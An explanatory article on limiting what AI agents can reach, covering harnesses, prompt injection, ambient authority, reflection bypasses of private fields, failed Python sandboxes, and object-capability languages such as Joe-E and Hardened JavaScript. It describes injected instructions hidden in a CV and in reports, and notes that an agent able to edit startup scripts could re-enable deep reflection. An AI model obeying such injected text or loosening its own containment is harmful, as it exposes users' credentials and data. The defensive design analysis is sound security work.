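# Conventions, runtime enforcement and object capabilities as limits on what AI agents can reach

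## Three ways to limit what a program or an agent can reach

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or use resources such as files, passwords, network connections and accounts. Operating systems have done this since several people first shared one computer. Companies now connect language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, to software that carries out what the models write. The result is an AI *agent*, which can run commands, edit files and send messages. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. That freedom makes agents useful, but it also makes their access hard to plan. Someone can read a conventional program's code to find out which files it will open, but no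 such list exists for an agent until it has run.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the quarterly reports in one folder and write the summary to a new file. The same machine also holds saved passwords, other people's files and the login to a payment account. The agent needs access only to the reports and the new file. What prevents it from reaching the rest?

### How an agent acts

A model on its own can only return text. Everything else is the work of the *harness*, the program that runs the model. United Nations University, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), describes it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself. For the office job, the cycle goes like this:

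1. The harness assembles a *prompt*, the text that goes into the model. It contains the user's request, any standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a written request in a fixed format. Here it might be a call to `read_file` with the path `reports/q1.txt`.
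3. The harness parses the request and carries it out. In this case it opens the file.
4. The harness adds the file's contents to the prompt, as text, and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats, through the other reports and a last call that writes the summary, until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command, and the next prompt contains both the request and the file's contents, linked by an identifier. One user message can lead to hundreds of such calls.

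Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model runs nothing on its own and that either the developer's code or Anthropic's performs every operation. So an agent can act on a machine only through software that people wrote and can change, and they can build limits into that software.

The results come back as text in the same prompt as the user's instructions, which makes *prompt injection* possible. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads steers it towards someone else's goals. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing in that process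 separates an instruction from a document, whereas a database engine can keep commands and data apart because it processes them differently. In the office job, one of the reports might contain a line in white type asking for the saved passwords to be included in the summary.

Security engineers have long called this general pattern the *confused deputy* problem. A confused deputy is a program that has access for one purpose but is led by another party to use it for theirs. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies, and advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also lists risks that don't involve an attacker: users who carelessly direct an agent to do harm, and models that take a harmful step nobody asked for.

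### Ask, check, or never supply

The easiest limit to set is a request in the prompt. The user or developer tells the model to read only the reports folder, write only the summary, and leave everything else alone. The harness doesn't enforce this request, so if the model still produces a call to read the password file, the harness opens it.

A *convention-based limit* holds only while the code or agent concerned complies with it. In Python, programmers put an underscore at the start of a name to ask others to leave that item alone, but nothing happens to those who don't. Other languages have a `private` keyword, which looks stricter, but programs can often get around it using *reflection*, the language features that let a program inspect and change its own structure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the same weakness in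 whole computer systems. Many commercial systems of the day had features that prevented mistakes but none that would stop a determined user. Such features do some good, since a breach is then more likely to be deliberate than accidental, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it an error to claim that they provide any security.

One advantage of requests is that they can cover a wider range of behavior than any other kind of limit. A user can ask an agent to keep the tone neutral or to leave out anything that would embarrass a colleague, and no file permission can express either instruction.

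A firmer approach is to check each attempt to use an object. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who knows which users may pass. In the office job, the harness or the operating system beneath it checks every requested path against a rule that the agent may read inside the reports folder and may write the summary file. It refuses a call for the password file regardless of how the model worded the call or what text led to it.

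A guard must check every access to every object, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. Checking an agent's tool calls is not enough if one of the tools runs shell commands. The model can write a script and start it with a single tool call, and the script may then open a thousand files without another request to the harness.

The same survey advises designers to give the guard a list of what is allowed and have it refuse everything else, a principle it calls fail-safe defaults. If somebody leaves a needed file off that list, the job fails and somebody notices. If the guard instead uses a list of forbidden files, a missing entry lets the access through, and in normal use nobody may ever find out.

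The third approach is to give the agent access only to what its task requires. The agent runs in an environment that contains the reports, which it can read but not change, and one open file for the summary. The passwords, other people's files and the payment login are not in that environment, so no rule about them is needed, and requests for them fail even if an injected instruction leads the model to make them. Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter the enclosed environment cannot leak out of it, whether because of a user, an attacker or the model.

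Checking and not supplying are both *runtime-enforced limits*, meaning that the language, the operating system or the tool server enforces them whatever the code or agent tries. A check happens at each use and can take into account what the agent is about to do, whereas the decision not to supply something is made once, when access is granted, and leaves nothing to judge later.

Real products mix all of these. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an instruction in the prompt affects what the model attempts but not what the program permits. A rule against the delete command blocks matching calls but leaves the shell tool in place. A rule that denies the shell tool without specifying a command removes the tool from the model's prompt. Removing the shell doesn't necessarily cut off the resources it could reach, because a separate file-reading tool may still be able to open the password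 file.

### Why programs start with too much

Most computers withhold little from programs. A program started on an ordinary desktop machine can use nearly everything its user can. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but it runs with all of the user's access. It could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules.

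This is called *ambient authority*, meaning access that code has because of who runs it, not because it was given that access for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it finds the person in front of it worthy. Unix, the family of operating systems from which Linux and macOS descend, works this way when a program opens a file. The program gives the file's name but no credential, and the account it runs under determines whether the attempt succeeds. Like Solitaire, an agent that the user starts from a normal account can reach the passwords and the payment login before it has read a line of the first report. Some of this access is deliberate. Anthropic gives Claude Code access to the user's files, shell and network, reasoning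 that a coding agent without them would be of limited use.

Miller and Shapiro show the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two pieces of text. It must find and open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might ever name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files first and hands the program two open connections. The result is the same, and the program would need no access to anything else on the disk. (On an ordinary system it has that access anyway. The example shows only that it could do without.)

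An open connection of this sort is close to what security researchers call an *object capability*, or capability for short, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. In an object-capability system, code can act only on things for which it has received such a reference. AI companies use "capabilities" differently, to mean what a model is able to do. From here on, *capability* means such a reference, and *ability* means what a model can do.

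In most harnesses, a tool call works like `cp`. The model writes a path such as `reports/q1.txt`, and the harness looks it up using its own access, which is usually the user's. The harness would do the same for any other path unless something blocked it.

### Least privilege, permission and authority

The aim behind all of this is called the principle of *least privilege*. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo about an early time-sharing system, credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder later wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to shorten the list of programs that someone must examine after a misuse. For the office job, the least set is easy to write down,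 since it consists of permission to read these reports and write this file.

Privilege is harder to define. *Permission* is what a program may act on directly, while *authority* is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. Miller and Shapiro give the example of two programs, Alice and Bob. Bob has no permission to read a certain file, but Alice does and sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, though no table of permissions records it. Similarly, the agent in the office might have no permission to touch the payment account but still be able to send messages to an accounting program that pays any invoice it receives. An administrator who looked only at permissions would conclude that the money was safe. Miller and Shapiro note that nobody has settled whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the two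 differ greatly. For an agent, authority is what matters, because its tools are mostly other programs.

Every limit also depends on a *trusted computing base*, the set of parts that must work correctly for the limit to hold. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in the glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as including all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For a check on file paths, it includes the code that parses the path, the operating system and the processor. For a written instruction to the agent, it also includes the model, since the instruction has no effect unless the model follows it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough to inspect line by line, because their flaws do not show up in normal use, but nobody can inspect a language model that way.

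### How far withholding could go

Object-capability systems, which go back to a design Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in 1966, limit what ordinary code can reach by controlling which references it receives. Can the same method limit which tools, files, credentials and networks a deployed AI agent can reach, so that the safety of everything the agent wasn't given access to no longer depends on the model behaving well or the user reading every warning?

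Object capabilities can probably limit AI agents, but only partly. The model deals only in text and cannot hold an unforgeable reference, so the harness and the operating system have to hold references on its behalf. That is an engineering problem that can plausibly be solved. Broad tools like the shell are a harder problem, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from them, and giving an agent the shell may let it do whatever the account can do.

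An agent can also cause harm using only the access its job requires. An injected line in one report could make the agent's summary false. The summary might also reveal confidential figures to a reader who should not see them.

Finally, someone has to decide what access to grant, often before anyone knows what the task needs. Anthropic describes an agent that files travel receipts and finds, partway through, that a hotel charge exceeds a nightly limit it has never seen. The rule is in an expense policy on the company's shared drive. The agent asks the user for permission to fetch the policy, and the user has to decide how much of the drive the agent may access.

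## Private fields, naming conventions and how reflection gets past them

Programs often need to share only part of what an object can do. Suppose the harness in the office job runs a short program that the model wrote, and gives it an object for reading one quarterly report. The object keeps the open file in a *field*, a named slot for data. The file can be changed as well as read, but the object offers only one operation, `read`. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one in this way is called *attenuation*. It works only if the program can't reach inside the object and take the file.

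Most popular languages let programmers mark a field as private. What happens when other code ignores the mark varies a great deal.

### Five ways to mark a field private

Python's single underscore is the weakest.

```python
class ReadOnlyReport:
    def __init__(self, file):
        self._file = file
    def read(self):
        return self._file.read()

report._file.write("new figures")    # works
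```

The last line is outside the class (the block of code that defines the object), and Python runs it like any other line. The underscore's one small mechanical effect is that Python normally skips names starting with it when a programmer imports everything from a file at once.

Two underscores look stricter.

```python
self.__file = file               # inside the class

report.__file                    # fails: no such name
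report._ReadOnlyReport__file     # returns the file
```

Python has only renamed the field, by putting an underscore and the class name in front. Programmers call this *name mangling*, and it keeps related classes from accidentally overwriting each other's fields. If somebody extends `ReadOnlyReport` and uses `__file` for something else, the two fields get different names. The renaming rule is public, and Python's `vars` function lists the new name.

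TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations. Its compiler checks the annotations and then erases them, so that plain JavaScript is what actually runs.

```typescript
class ReadOnlyReport {
  constructor(private file: ReportFile) {}
  read() { return this.file.read(); }
}

report.file.write("new figures");            // compiler error
(report as any).file.write("new figures");   // compiles and works
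```

The compiler catches the honest mistake on the second-to-last line, but the last line switches off type checking for `report`. A JavaScript library in the same program never goes through the compiler, so it can treat `file` as an ordinary field.

Java's `private` still applies when the program runs. The compiler rejects outside access, and so does the Java virtual machine (JVM), the program that executes compiled Java. But Java also has a large library for reflection. Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, separate several powers that go under that name, among them introspection, in which a program examines its own structure, and self-modification, in which it changes that structure. They class Java's library as introspection only. That turns out to be enough:

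```java
Field f = ReadOnlyReport.class.getDeclaredField("file");
f.setAccessible(true);
ReportFile file = (ReportFile) f.get(report);
file.write("new figures");
```

The first line gets an object that describes the field, and `setAccessible(true)` turns off the privacy check for that object. Oracle's guide *Preparing for final Field Mutation Restrictions* calls this *deep reflection*, meaning reflection that bypasses the boundaries around a class's data.

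JavaScript's own private fields, which begin with a hash sign, are the strongest of the five.

```javascript
class ReadOnlyReport {
  #file;
  constructor(file) { this.#file = file; }
  read() { return this.#file.read(); }
}

report["#file"]    // undefined: no such field
// report.#file out here is a syntax error, so the script never starts
```

JavaScript's reflection functions don't list `#file`, and the language has no counterpart of `setAccessible`. Ordinary code outside the class can't name the field, but it may still get the file because JavaScript lets programs replace methods that many objects share. If hostile code has replaced the `read` method that all such files use, the replacement receives the file the next time `ReadOnlyReport` calls `read`. To prevent such replacements, Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, freezes JavaScript's built-in shared objects and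 lets programmers freeze their own.

| Marker | Who can get past it | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Python `_file` | Any code that uses the name | Nothing inside Python; the data has to live in another process |
| Python `__file` | Any code that uses the longer name | The same |
| TypeScript `private` | Plain JavaScript, and TypeScript that switches off the type check | A `#file` field |
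| Java `private` | Code that uses deep reflection; native code, which runs outside the JVM's checks | A module that keeps the class closed to that code, and a ban on native code |
| JavaScript `#file` | People with a debugger, anyone who can edit the source, and code that has replaced a shared method | Control over the source and the debugger, and frozen shared objects |

Both Python markers are convention-based limits, and so is TypeScript's once the program is running. JavaScript's `#file` is a runtime-enforced limit. Java's `private` can be either, depending on how the application's developer has packaged and configured the program.

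### What privacy markers protect

Privacy markers are mostly meant to let a maintainer change the inside of a class without breaking other people's programs. They are mostly not meant to keep out attackers, so the ways around them are less alarming than they may seem. A colleague who sees `_file` knows that the name may be gone next month. An underscore is usually enough for this purpose, since the colleague gains little by ignoring it and will have to fix any of their own code that breaks.

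Private fields also reduce the amount of code a person has to read. In the policy document *JEP draft*, three of Java's developers (Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold, 2023) give the example of a counter that should always hold an even number. It has two methods, one that adds two and one that subtracts two. If the number is in a public field, the class itself is correct, but any line in the program could set the field to seven, so a programmer who relies on the number being even has to check every line. If the field is truly private, the programmer only has to read the class. Deep reflection brings the problem back, because the programmer must then rule out its use in every library the program loads.

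An attacker can exploit this without running any code. Pressler and colleagues describe a library that rebuilds objects from stored text. It uses deep reflection to set the counter's private field directly, bypassing the methods that keep the number even. If the application doesn't check the text first, someone can make the counter odd by putting an odd number in the text. The library works as its users intend, but it is a confused deputy because it lets whoever wrote the text use its power to set private fields.

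Reflection has plenty of legitimate users, including debuggers, test tools and libraries that save and restore objects. Java's developers therefore couldn't simply delete it.

### How Java tightened its rules

Java 9, released in 2017, added *modules*, bundles of code that declare which of their parts other modules may use. This boundary also applies to deep reflection, so the call to `setAccessible` in the example fails if `ReadOnlyReport` belongs to a module that hasn't opened that part of its code. Older code that doesn't use modules loads from the class path, where no such boundary separates one library from another.

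The Java Development Kit (JDK), which includes Java's own libraries, was divided into modules in the same release. Many outside libraries relied on its internal parts, and an immediate ban would have broken them, so the ban arrived in the three phases described in *JEP 500*, a slide presentation (Buckley, 2026). (JEP stands for JDK Enhancement Proposal, a document describing a planned change.) Java 9 still permitted the access, with a warning. *JEP 396* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2020) made refusal the default in Java 16, though users could still choose the relaxed setting. *JEP 403* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021) removed that choice in Java 17, so no single option reopens all the internals, and an application's developer has to open packages by name. Both proposals left a few heavily used internals available, notably a class called `sun.misc.Unsafe`, which can write to memory without safety checks.

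The same sequence has now begun for `final` fields. A program sets a `final` field once, when it creates the object, and ordinary code can't assign to it again. Reflection has been able to since Java 5, which added this ability for libraries that rebuild objects from stored data. Pressler and Buckley (2025), in *JEP 500*, call this a poor choice in retrospect. Relatively little code changes `final` fields, but the JVM can't determine in advance which ones a library will change. Neither the JVM nor a programmer can therefore fully rely on a `final` field keeping its value, and the JVM loses optimizations such as computing a constant expression once and reusing the result.

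JEP 500 took effect in Java 26, in March 2026. Code that changes a final field through reflection now has to meet three conditions:

- its call to `setAccessible` has succeeded, as before;
- the package that contains the field is open to the module making the change;
- the application's developer has enabled changes to final fields for that module.

For now, if code fails the second or third condition, the JVM still allows the change but prints a warning that identifies the field and the code responsible, at most once per module. A later release will raise an error instead. Java 27 came out on 15 September 2026, according to HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)*, and none of the nine features that InfoQ (2026) lists for it changes the default. Buckley's slides give only the placeholders "YY" and "ZZ" for the releases of the remaining two phases.

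So in Java 27 a final field is still a convention-based limit as far as reflection is concerned, though changing one this way triggers a warning. JEP 500 also doesn't stop the code that took the file out of `ReadOnlyReport`, because that code reads a private field and doesn't change a final one. The module boundary would stop it.

Two other routes remain open. Libraries that rebuild stored objects can still fill in final fields through a special interface, but only in classes that their programmers have marked as suitable for storage. Native code, typically written in C and loaded into the same process, can also write to Java's fields. In *RFR*, a message from the code review for JEP 500, Bateman (2025) notes that the interface for native code has never checked access and that nobody has proposed to change this. Java instead restricts the loading and calling of native code, which produces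 a warning, and in future an error, unless the application's developer has allowed it.

### Why the owner can switch the protection off

A developer who needs a library that changes final fields can start the program like this:

```
java --enable-final-field-mutation=M1,M2 ...
```

Modules `M1` and `M2` may continue to do it. A similar option, `--add-opens`, opens a package to reflection. Pressler and colleagues regard such overrides as part of the policy, which they call *integrity by default*. Under this policy, every guarantee in the language holds unless somebody overrides it at the highest level of the program, which the application's developer can do but a library's author can't.

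Pressler and Buckley argue that the application's developer should decide whether to allow deep reflection, because the developer answers to the users when something goes wrong and library authors don't. Including a library doesn't amount to consent, because the developer may not know that it uses deep reflection, or even that it is present, as one library often brings in others several layers down. An explicit option leaves the decision to the developer and creates a record that an auditor can read. Pressler and Buckley considered having developers list the modules whose fields others may change, but chose a list of the modules that make the changes, since those are the ones that somebody ought to fix.

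Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) argues that an application's developers or operators should decide how to trade off the benefits of reflection against the damage it can do, because the application gets both.

This is a sensible division of power between a developer and the libraries in a program, but it gives no protection against a party that controls how the program starts. Developers can set the option in a startup script or an environment variable (a named setting that programs inherit from the system), and a coding agent with permission to edit that script can set it too. Pressler and colleagues accept a similar limit. Java code can use ordinary file operations to alter a compiled class on disk before the JVM loads it, and they leave it to the operating system to prevent this. In their view, whatever provides a component is best placed to enforce its integrity. The language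 cannot enforce its restrictions on an agent that can write to the application's files.

### Restricted Python

Java's developers were protecting programs from careless libraries. Some Python developers attempted the harder task of running hostile code inside the ordinary Python interpreter.

Python used to include two modules for restricting what code could reach. `rexec` ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions. `Bastion` wrapped an object so that outside code could reach only approved names. By default it approved every name that didn't start with an underscore, which turned the naming convention into an enforced rule. Python 2.2 reworked the relation between classes and built-in types, which created new paths from ordinary objects to their internals. The developers found no easy way to close these paths, so they disabled both modules in version 2.3, in 2003, and left them out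 of Python 3.

People still wanted to run untrusted Python. A developer, Tav, wrote a small sandbox to contain it and challenged Python's core developers to break out, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner thought the idea was worth saving and built on it. He released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010 and spent about three years on the project. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes how it ended.

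pysandbox ran untrusted code in a fresh, empty *namespace*, the table of names that a piece of code can use. As Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails*, it had a list of permitted built-in functions, but for the attributes of objects it had a list of forbidden ones. A list of the second kind has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder warned of.

The first hole appeared after three months. It let untrusted code change a shared table that the sandbox's own protections relied on. Stinner blocked the operations that did this, and somebody found another operation with the same effect. More holes followed seven months later. In 2013, a security challenge targeting pysandbox turned up two more in less than a day. One used Python's error messages, which quote the offending line of source code, to read files from the disk. The other followed links from Python's record of an error back to the trusted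 code's variables.

Stinner fixed both but still gave up on the sandbox. He concluded that Python's introspection features left too many ways out, and that the file-reading hole proved the design wrong, because blocking the function that opens files doesn't help if unrelated functions can reach the disk. The trusted computing base was also very large. Two of the main source directories of Python 3.4 held more than 126,000 lines of C, and one bug in them might be enough to escape the sandbox. When another developer tried to revive restricted Python in 2016, Stinner made the same objection to a much smaller sandbox, where access to text strings alone exposed some 20,000 lines. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes his message.

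The repairs had meanwhile made pysandbox nearly useless. Programs inside it couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, a basic operation in Python, and code outside it couldn't pass arbitrary objects in. Stinner judged it unfit for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. A warning on the project page now advises people to run Python inside a sandbox rather than build a sandbox inside Python.

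The operating system can enforce a barrier around the entire Python process. *Add a frozendict builtin type*, an earlier message by Stinner, describes one such design in PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python. The untrusted code runs in a process with no privileges, and a second process checks each request the first makes to the operating system. Coghlan (2013), replying in *The pysandbox project is broken*, wrote that operating-system mechanisms were the only ones he trusted even remotely. He added that Lua, a much smaller language, was also hard to secure from inside.

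A large team would have faced the same problem as the one volunteer. It would have had to find every route out of the interpreter, while an attacker needed only one, and each new version of Python could add more routes. A designer who gives a program no powers at first and adds them one at a time doesn't have to do that search.

Stinner's pysandbox began with an empty namespace, but it still failed because each object he put into it carried links to its class, and from there to much of the interpreter. Roughly speaking, a program's permissions are the names visible to it, and its authority includes everything it can reach by following links from them. To start a program with no authority, a designer needs a language in which a reference leads only where its creator intended. Glenn Linderman made a related point in the same discussion, quoted in Coghlan's later reply. He argued that if the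 fault lay in the design of the language, a new implementation wouldn't help, and the remedy would be a new language or a restricted subset. Joe-E is such a subset, based on Java. Some builders of AI agents have taken a similar approach, writing small interpreters for agent code or banning reflection in the Scala code that an agent writes.

### Mirrors

Banning reflection also takes it away from the debuggers and test tools that need it. Bracha and Ungar describe a design that would let a system supply it to some programs and withhold it from others. In Java and most similar languages, every object has a method that returns its class, and the class gives access to the rest of the reflection library. Any code that holds an object therefore holds the start of a path into reflection. Bracha and Ungar move these operations into separate objects called *mirrors*:

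```
report.getClass()            // ordinary design: every object offers this
Reflection.reflect(report)   // mirror design: a separate service makes a mirror
```

The `report` object in the second design has no reflective methods. To examine it, a program must first get a mirror on it from the service, called a mirror factory. If a program contains no reference to the factory, its developer can leave reflection out. This is difficult in the ordinary design because programs also use the classes that provide reflection for everyday tasks such as creating objects.

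Bracha and Ungar mainly wanted tools that could examine programs on other machines, and applications small enough for the phones of 2004. They mention only briefly that switching reflection on and off is useful for security. They also concede that mirrors can be a nuisance. For example, printing a list as "A List containing (a Car, a Truck)" requires a mirror to get the name of the class, but not to get the list's contents.

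Separating reflection from ordinary objects doesn't restrict it unless access to the code that creates mirrors is also controlled. In Bracha and Ungar's sketch, that code is a public method, `Reflection.reflect`, which any code can call on any object it holds. *Mirror primitives*, a 2009 post to a mailing list for the programming language Squeak, argues that a secure system would only have to control the creation of mirrors. According to the post, Self, the language that introduced mirrors, let anybody create a mirror on anything.

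Once the factory is controlled, a mirror becomes a capability. The harness could give a debugger a mirror that opens every field, and give the model's program either no mirror or one that covers only the program's own objects. A full mirror on `report` would still expose the file inside it, so giving someone that mirror in effect gives them the file too.

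## How object-capability systems enforce access

In Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn's 1966 design for computers that run many programs at once, each running program has a numbered list of capabilities. The operating system keeps this list where the program can't write to it. To use a file, the program gives a number, such as 3, and the operating system looks up that entry. A program can make up any number, but a number with no entry gives it no access. Whoever starts a new program supplies its code and its list, so the program begins with the capabilities its creator chose.

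*Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral dissertation, describes programming languages that work in the same way, in particular one called E. An object in such a language consists of code and references to other objects. These references are its capabilities, so the language needs no separate table of permissions.

Plain data, such as a number or a piece of text, gives a program information but no access, so it isn't a capability. Any program that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is somebody's private key. An object-capability system can limit which programs reach the object that stores a password, but not who uses the password once the text has left that object.

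### Four ways to come by a reference

Suppose that in the office job the harness and the model's program, `summariser`, are objects in a system of this kind. The harness runs three lines:

```javascript
const draft = makeDraft();
const reader = makeReader(folder);
summariser.start(reader);
```

Miller lists four ways in which an object can come to hold a reference, and the example contains all of them.

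1. *Initial conditions*: the harness already held `folder`, a reference to the reports folder, when the system started.
2. *Parenthood*: the harness creates `draft`, and at that moment nothing else has a reference to it.
3. *Endowment*: the harness creates `reader` and gives it `folder`, which the harness already had.
4. *Introduction*: the harness has references to both `summariser` and `reader`, and sends `summariser` a message that contains `reader`.

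An introducer needs a reference to both parties. `summariser` can't pass `reader` to a mail program unless it also has a reference to the mail program. Replies follow the same rule, since Miller treats a reply as a message to a small object that the caller created and sent with its request.

### What the language has to rule out

Ordinary languages offer other ways to get a reference. In C++, a program can turn any integer into a memory address and use whatever is stored there. The Java code that called `setAccessible` used reflection to get the file from `ReadOnlyReport`, although no other code had passed it a reference to the file.

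Shared state that programs can change is a third problem. A *static* field in Java belongs to a class rather than to any one object, so any code that can name the class can use the field. One program can leave a reference there for another to pick up without any introduction.

Names that give access to the outside world cause the most trouble in practice. Any Java code can write `new File("passwords.txt")`, and most JavaScript programs can call `fetch` to use the network. In a safe design, whoever loads a piece of code supplies a table that defines every name the code uses, and can withhold a resource by leaving it out. Miller calls a name that works without being in the table a *magic name*. The loader can't withhold anything that such a name gives access to. E has a few magic names too, such as `true`, but they give no access to anything. Miller judged that Java came very close to being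 an object-capability language and failed because some of its magic names carry authority.

### Joe-E

In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) turned Java into an object-capability language by removing features. Every Joe-E program is a Java program that also passes the Joe-E verifier, so programmers can keep Java's compiler and tools. Java already stops programs from turning numbers into references, except through native code, so the verifier rejects programs that define native methods. It also rejects calls that switch off privacy checks. A static field may hold only immutable data, and everything reachable from that data must also be immutable.

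The Java library took more work. Mettler and colleagues *tamed* it by listing the classes, constructors and methods that give access only through references, and Joe-E's verifier rejects any use of the rest. Java's file functions show why this is slow. `new File(path)` is not on the list because it turns text into access to any file. `getParentFile` is also left out because a program with one file could use it repeatedly to reach the disk's top folder. `new File(dir, child)` normally finds a named file inside a folder that the program already has, but if `dir` is null, Java's value for "no object", Java reads `child` as a full path and gives access to any file on the disk. Joe-E has its own version of this function, which rejects null.

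Some capabilities leak through error handling, where few programmers would look. When something goes wrong, Java code can *throw an exception*, an object that passes up through the calling code until some code catches it. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob calls Chuck and gives him a capability that Alice must not have. If Chuck throws an exception containing the capability and Bob doesn't catch it, Alice can catch it and get the capability. One of the holes in pysandbox also involved the record of an error. Joe-E requires exceptions to be immutable, so they can't carry capabilities.

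A hostile caller can use up memory just before it calls another object, so that the object fails halfway through a change and leaves its data inconsistent. If the caller can catch the out-of-memory error, it can exploit the inconsistency. Joe-E therefore prevents any Joe-E code from running after such an error, which requires banning `finally`, the Java keyword for clean-up code.

Without deep reflection, a reviewer can check a class such as the even-number counter by reading that class alone. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a log whose only method adds an entry, so no other Joe-E code can alter or remove entries. Another example is a graphics program that downloads decoders for new image formats. Each decoder must be immutable, and it receives an array of bytes and returns another. A malicious decoder can return the wrong picture, but it can't send anything over the network or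 keep data from one picture while it decodes the next.

Most of the evidence that people can write useful programs in Joe-E comes from its designers, Mettler and colleagues. They converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, and they describe a web server, Waterken, with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. Joe-E's rules don't restrict the ordinary Java, so reviewers must read it as carefully as they would without Joe-E. Most existing Java code isn't valid Joe-E, and the designers expect that programmers would need training.

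They also call taming a substantial weakness. A mistake in the list can open the whole system. Reviewers of a web browser written in E found that E's list had allowed several methods that gave too much access.

### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript applies the same ideas to a language with far more users. It adds three functions.

`lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that all JavaScript code shares, so nobody can replace their methods or hide references in them. It also closes a gap like the ones in Python. In ordinary JavaScript, every function links to the constructor that made it, and that constructor can turn text into new code with access to the global variables. A program that receives one harmless function can follow the link and reach the network. According to *SES*, the documentation for the library that adds Hardened JavaScript to existing systems, calling the constructor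 through that link after `lockdown` only produces an error.

`harden` freezes an object and everything a program can reach through its properties. Several programs can then share the object, and none of them can replace its `read` method with one that secretly monitors the others' calls. A hardened object isn't necessarily harmless, because its methods can still change variables that only they can access. A hardened counter, for example, can still count.

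A `Compartment` runs code with its own set of global names.

```javascript
lockdown();
const room = new Compartment({
  globals: { reader },
  __options__: true,     // a temporary requirement of the library
});
room.evaluate(programText);
```

The program in `programText` can use `reader` and the frozen built-ins. It cannot access `fetch`, and it can import only the modules that the compartment's creator supplies. Code outside the compartment keeps all its powers, since `lockdown` removes nothing from the environment where execution began. According to the documentation of Endo, a set of tools built on Hardened JavaScript, code in a compartment can get a capability in four ways: as an argument, a returned value, a global name or a module. The compartment's creator controls the global names and modules, while arguments and returned values arrive by introduction.

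Unlike Joe-E, Hardened JavaScript is in commercial use. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to contain plugins and to limit the outside libraries in its own product. Most such libraries are written on the assumption that `fetch` or a networking module is available, so a tool called LavaMoat works out which powers each library appears to need and writes them into a policy for a person to review. If a library already contains malicious code that uses the network, LavaMoat may list network access among the library's needs, and the policy will then allow it unless the reviewer catches it.

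### The argument from the graph

If objects can obtain references only in these four ways, a reviewer can set a limit on what a program will ever reach without reading its code. In a diagram of the system, each object is a point and each reference is an arrow from the object that holds it to the object it identifies. If at some moment no arrow in either direction connects a group of objects to the objects outside it, no arrow ever will.

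We can prove this by putting each new object on its creator's side and looking for the first arrow that crosses between the sides.

- Initial conditions add no arrows after the start.
- By parenthood, a creator gets an arrow to its new object, and both are on the same side.
- By endowment, a new object gets an arrow to something its creator already pointed to. If the new arrow crosses, the creator's arrow had crossed before it.
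- By introduction, one party gets an arrow to another, and the introducer already pointed to both. If the parties are on different sides, one of the introducer's arrows had already crossed.

A new reference can connect two groups of objects only if a chain of references already connects them, so groups that start out disconnected stay disconnected. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Garbage collectors rely on the same rule when they delete objects that a program can no longer reach. If the program could create a reference to a deleted object from nothing, the deletion would break it.

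The argument leaves out arrows to objects that can't change and that lead only to other objects that can't change, such as pieces of text or JavaScript's frozen `Array`. All programs share these objects, but a program can't leave a reference in them for another program to find.

In the office job, the arrows are:

```
harness    -> summariser, reader, reports folder, payment account
summariser -> reader
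reader     -> reports folder
```

Other people's files don't appear in the graph because nobody gave the harness a reference to them. `summariser` can therefore never read them, whatever text the model reads or code it writes. It currently has no path to the payment account either, but the harness holds references to both and could later give `summariser` a reference to the account.

The graph argument assumes that every object will do the worst its connections allow. This makes the argument safe to rely on, but it also means that a single well-connected object, like the harness, can keep the argument from establishing useful limits on what the objects around it can reach.

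### Reading the code in between

Miller and Shapiro get a tighter limit by reading the code of a few objects that sit between the others. `reader` is one of them:

```javascript
function makeReader(folder) {
  return harden({
    read(name) { return folder.read(name); }
  });
}
```

The code of `reader` prevents `summariser` from changing the reports. The graph alone doesn't show this, because its arrows lead from `summariser` through `reader` to the folder. `reader` has one method, which gets a file's text from the folder and returns it. It never calls `folder.write` or returns `folder`.

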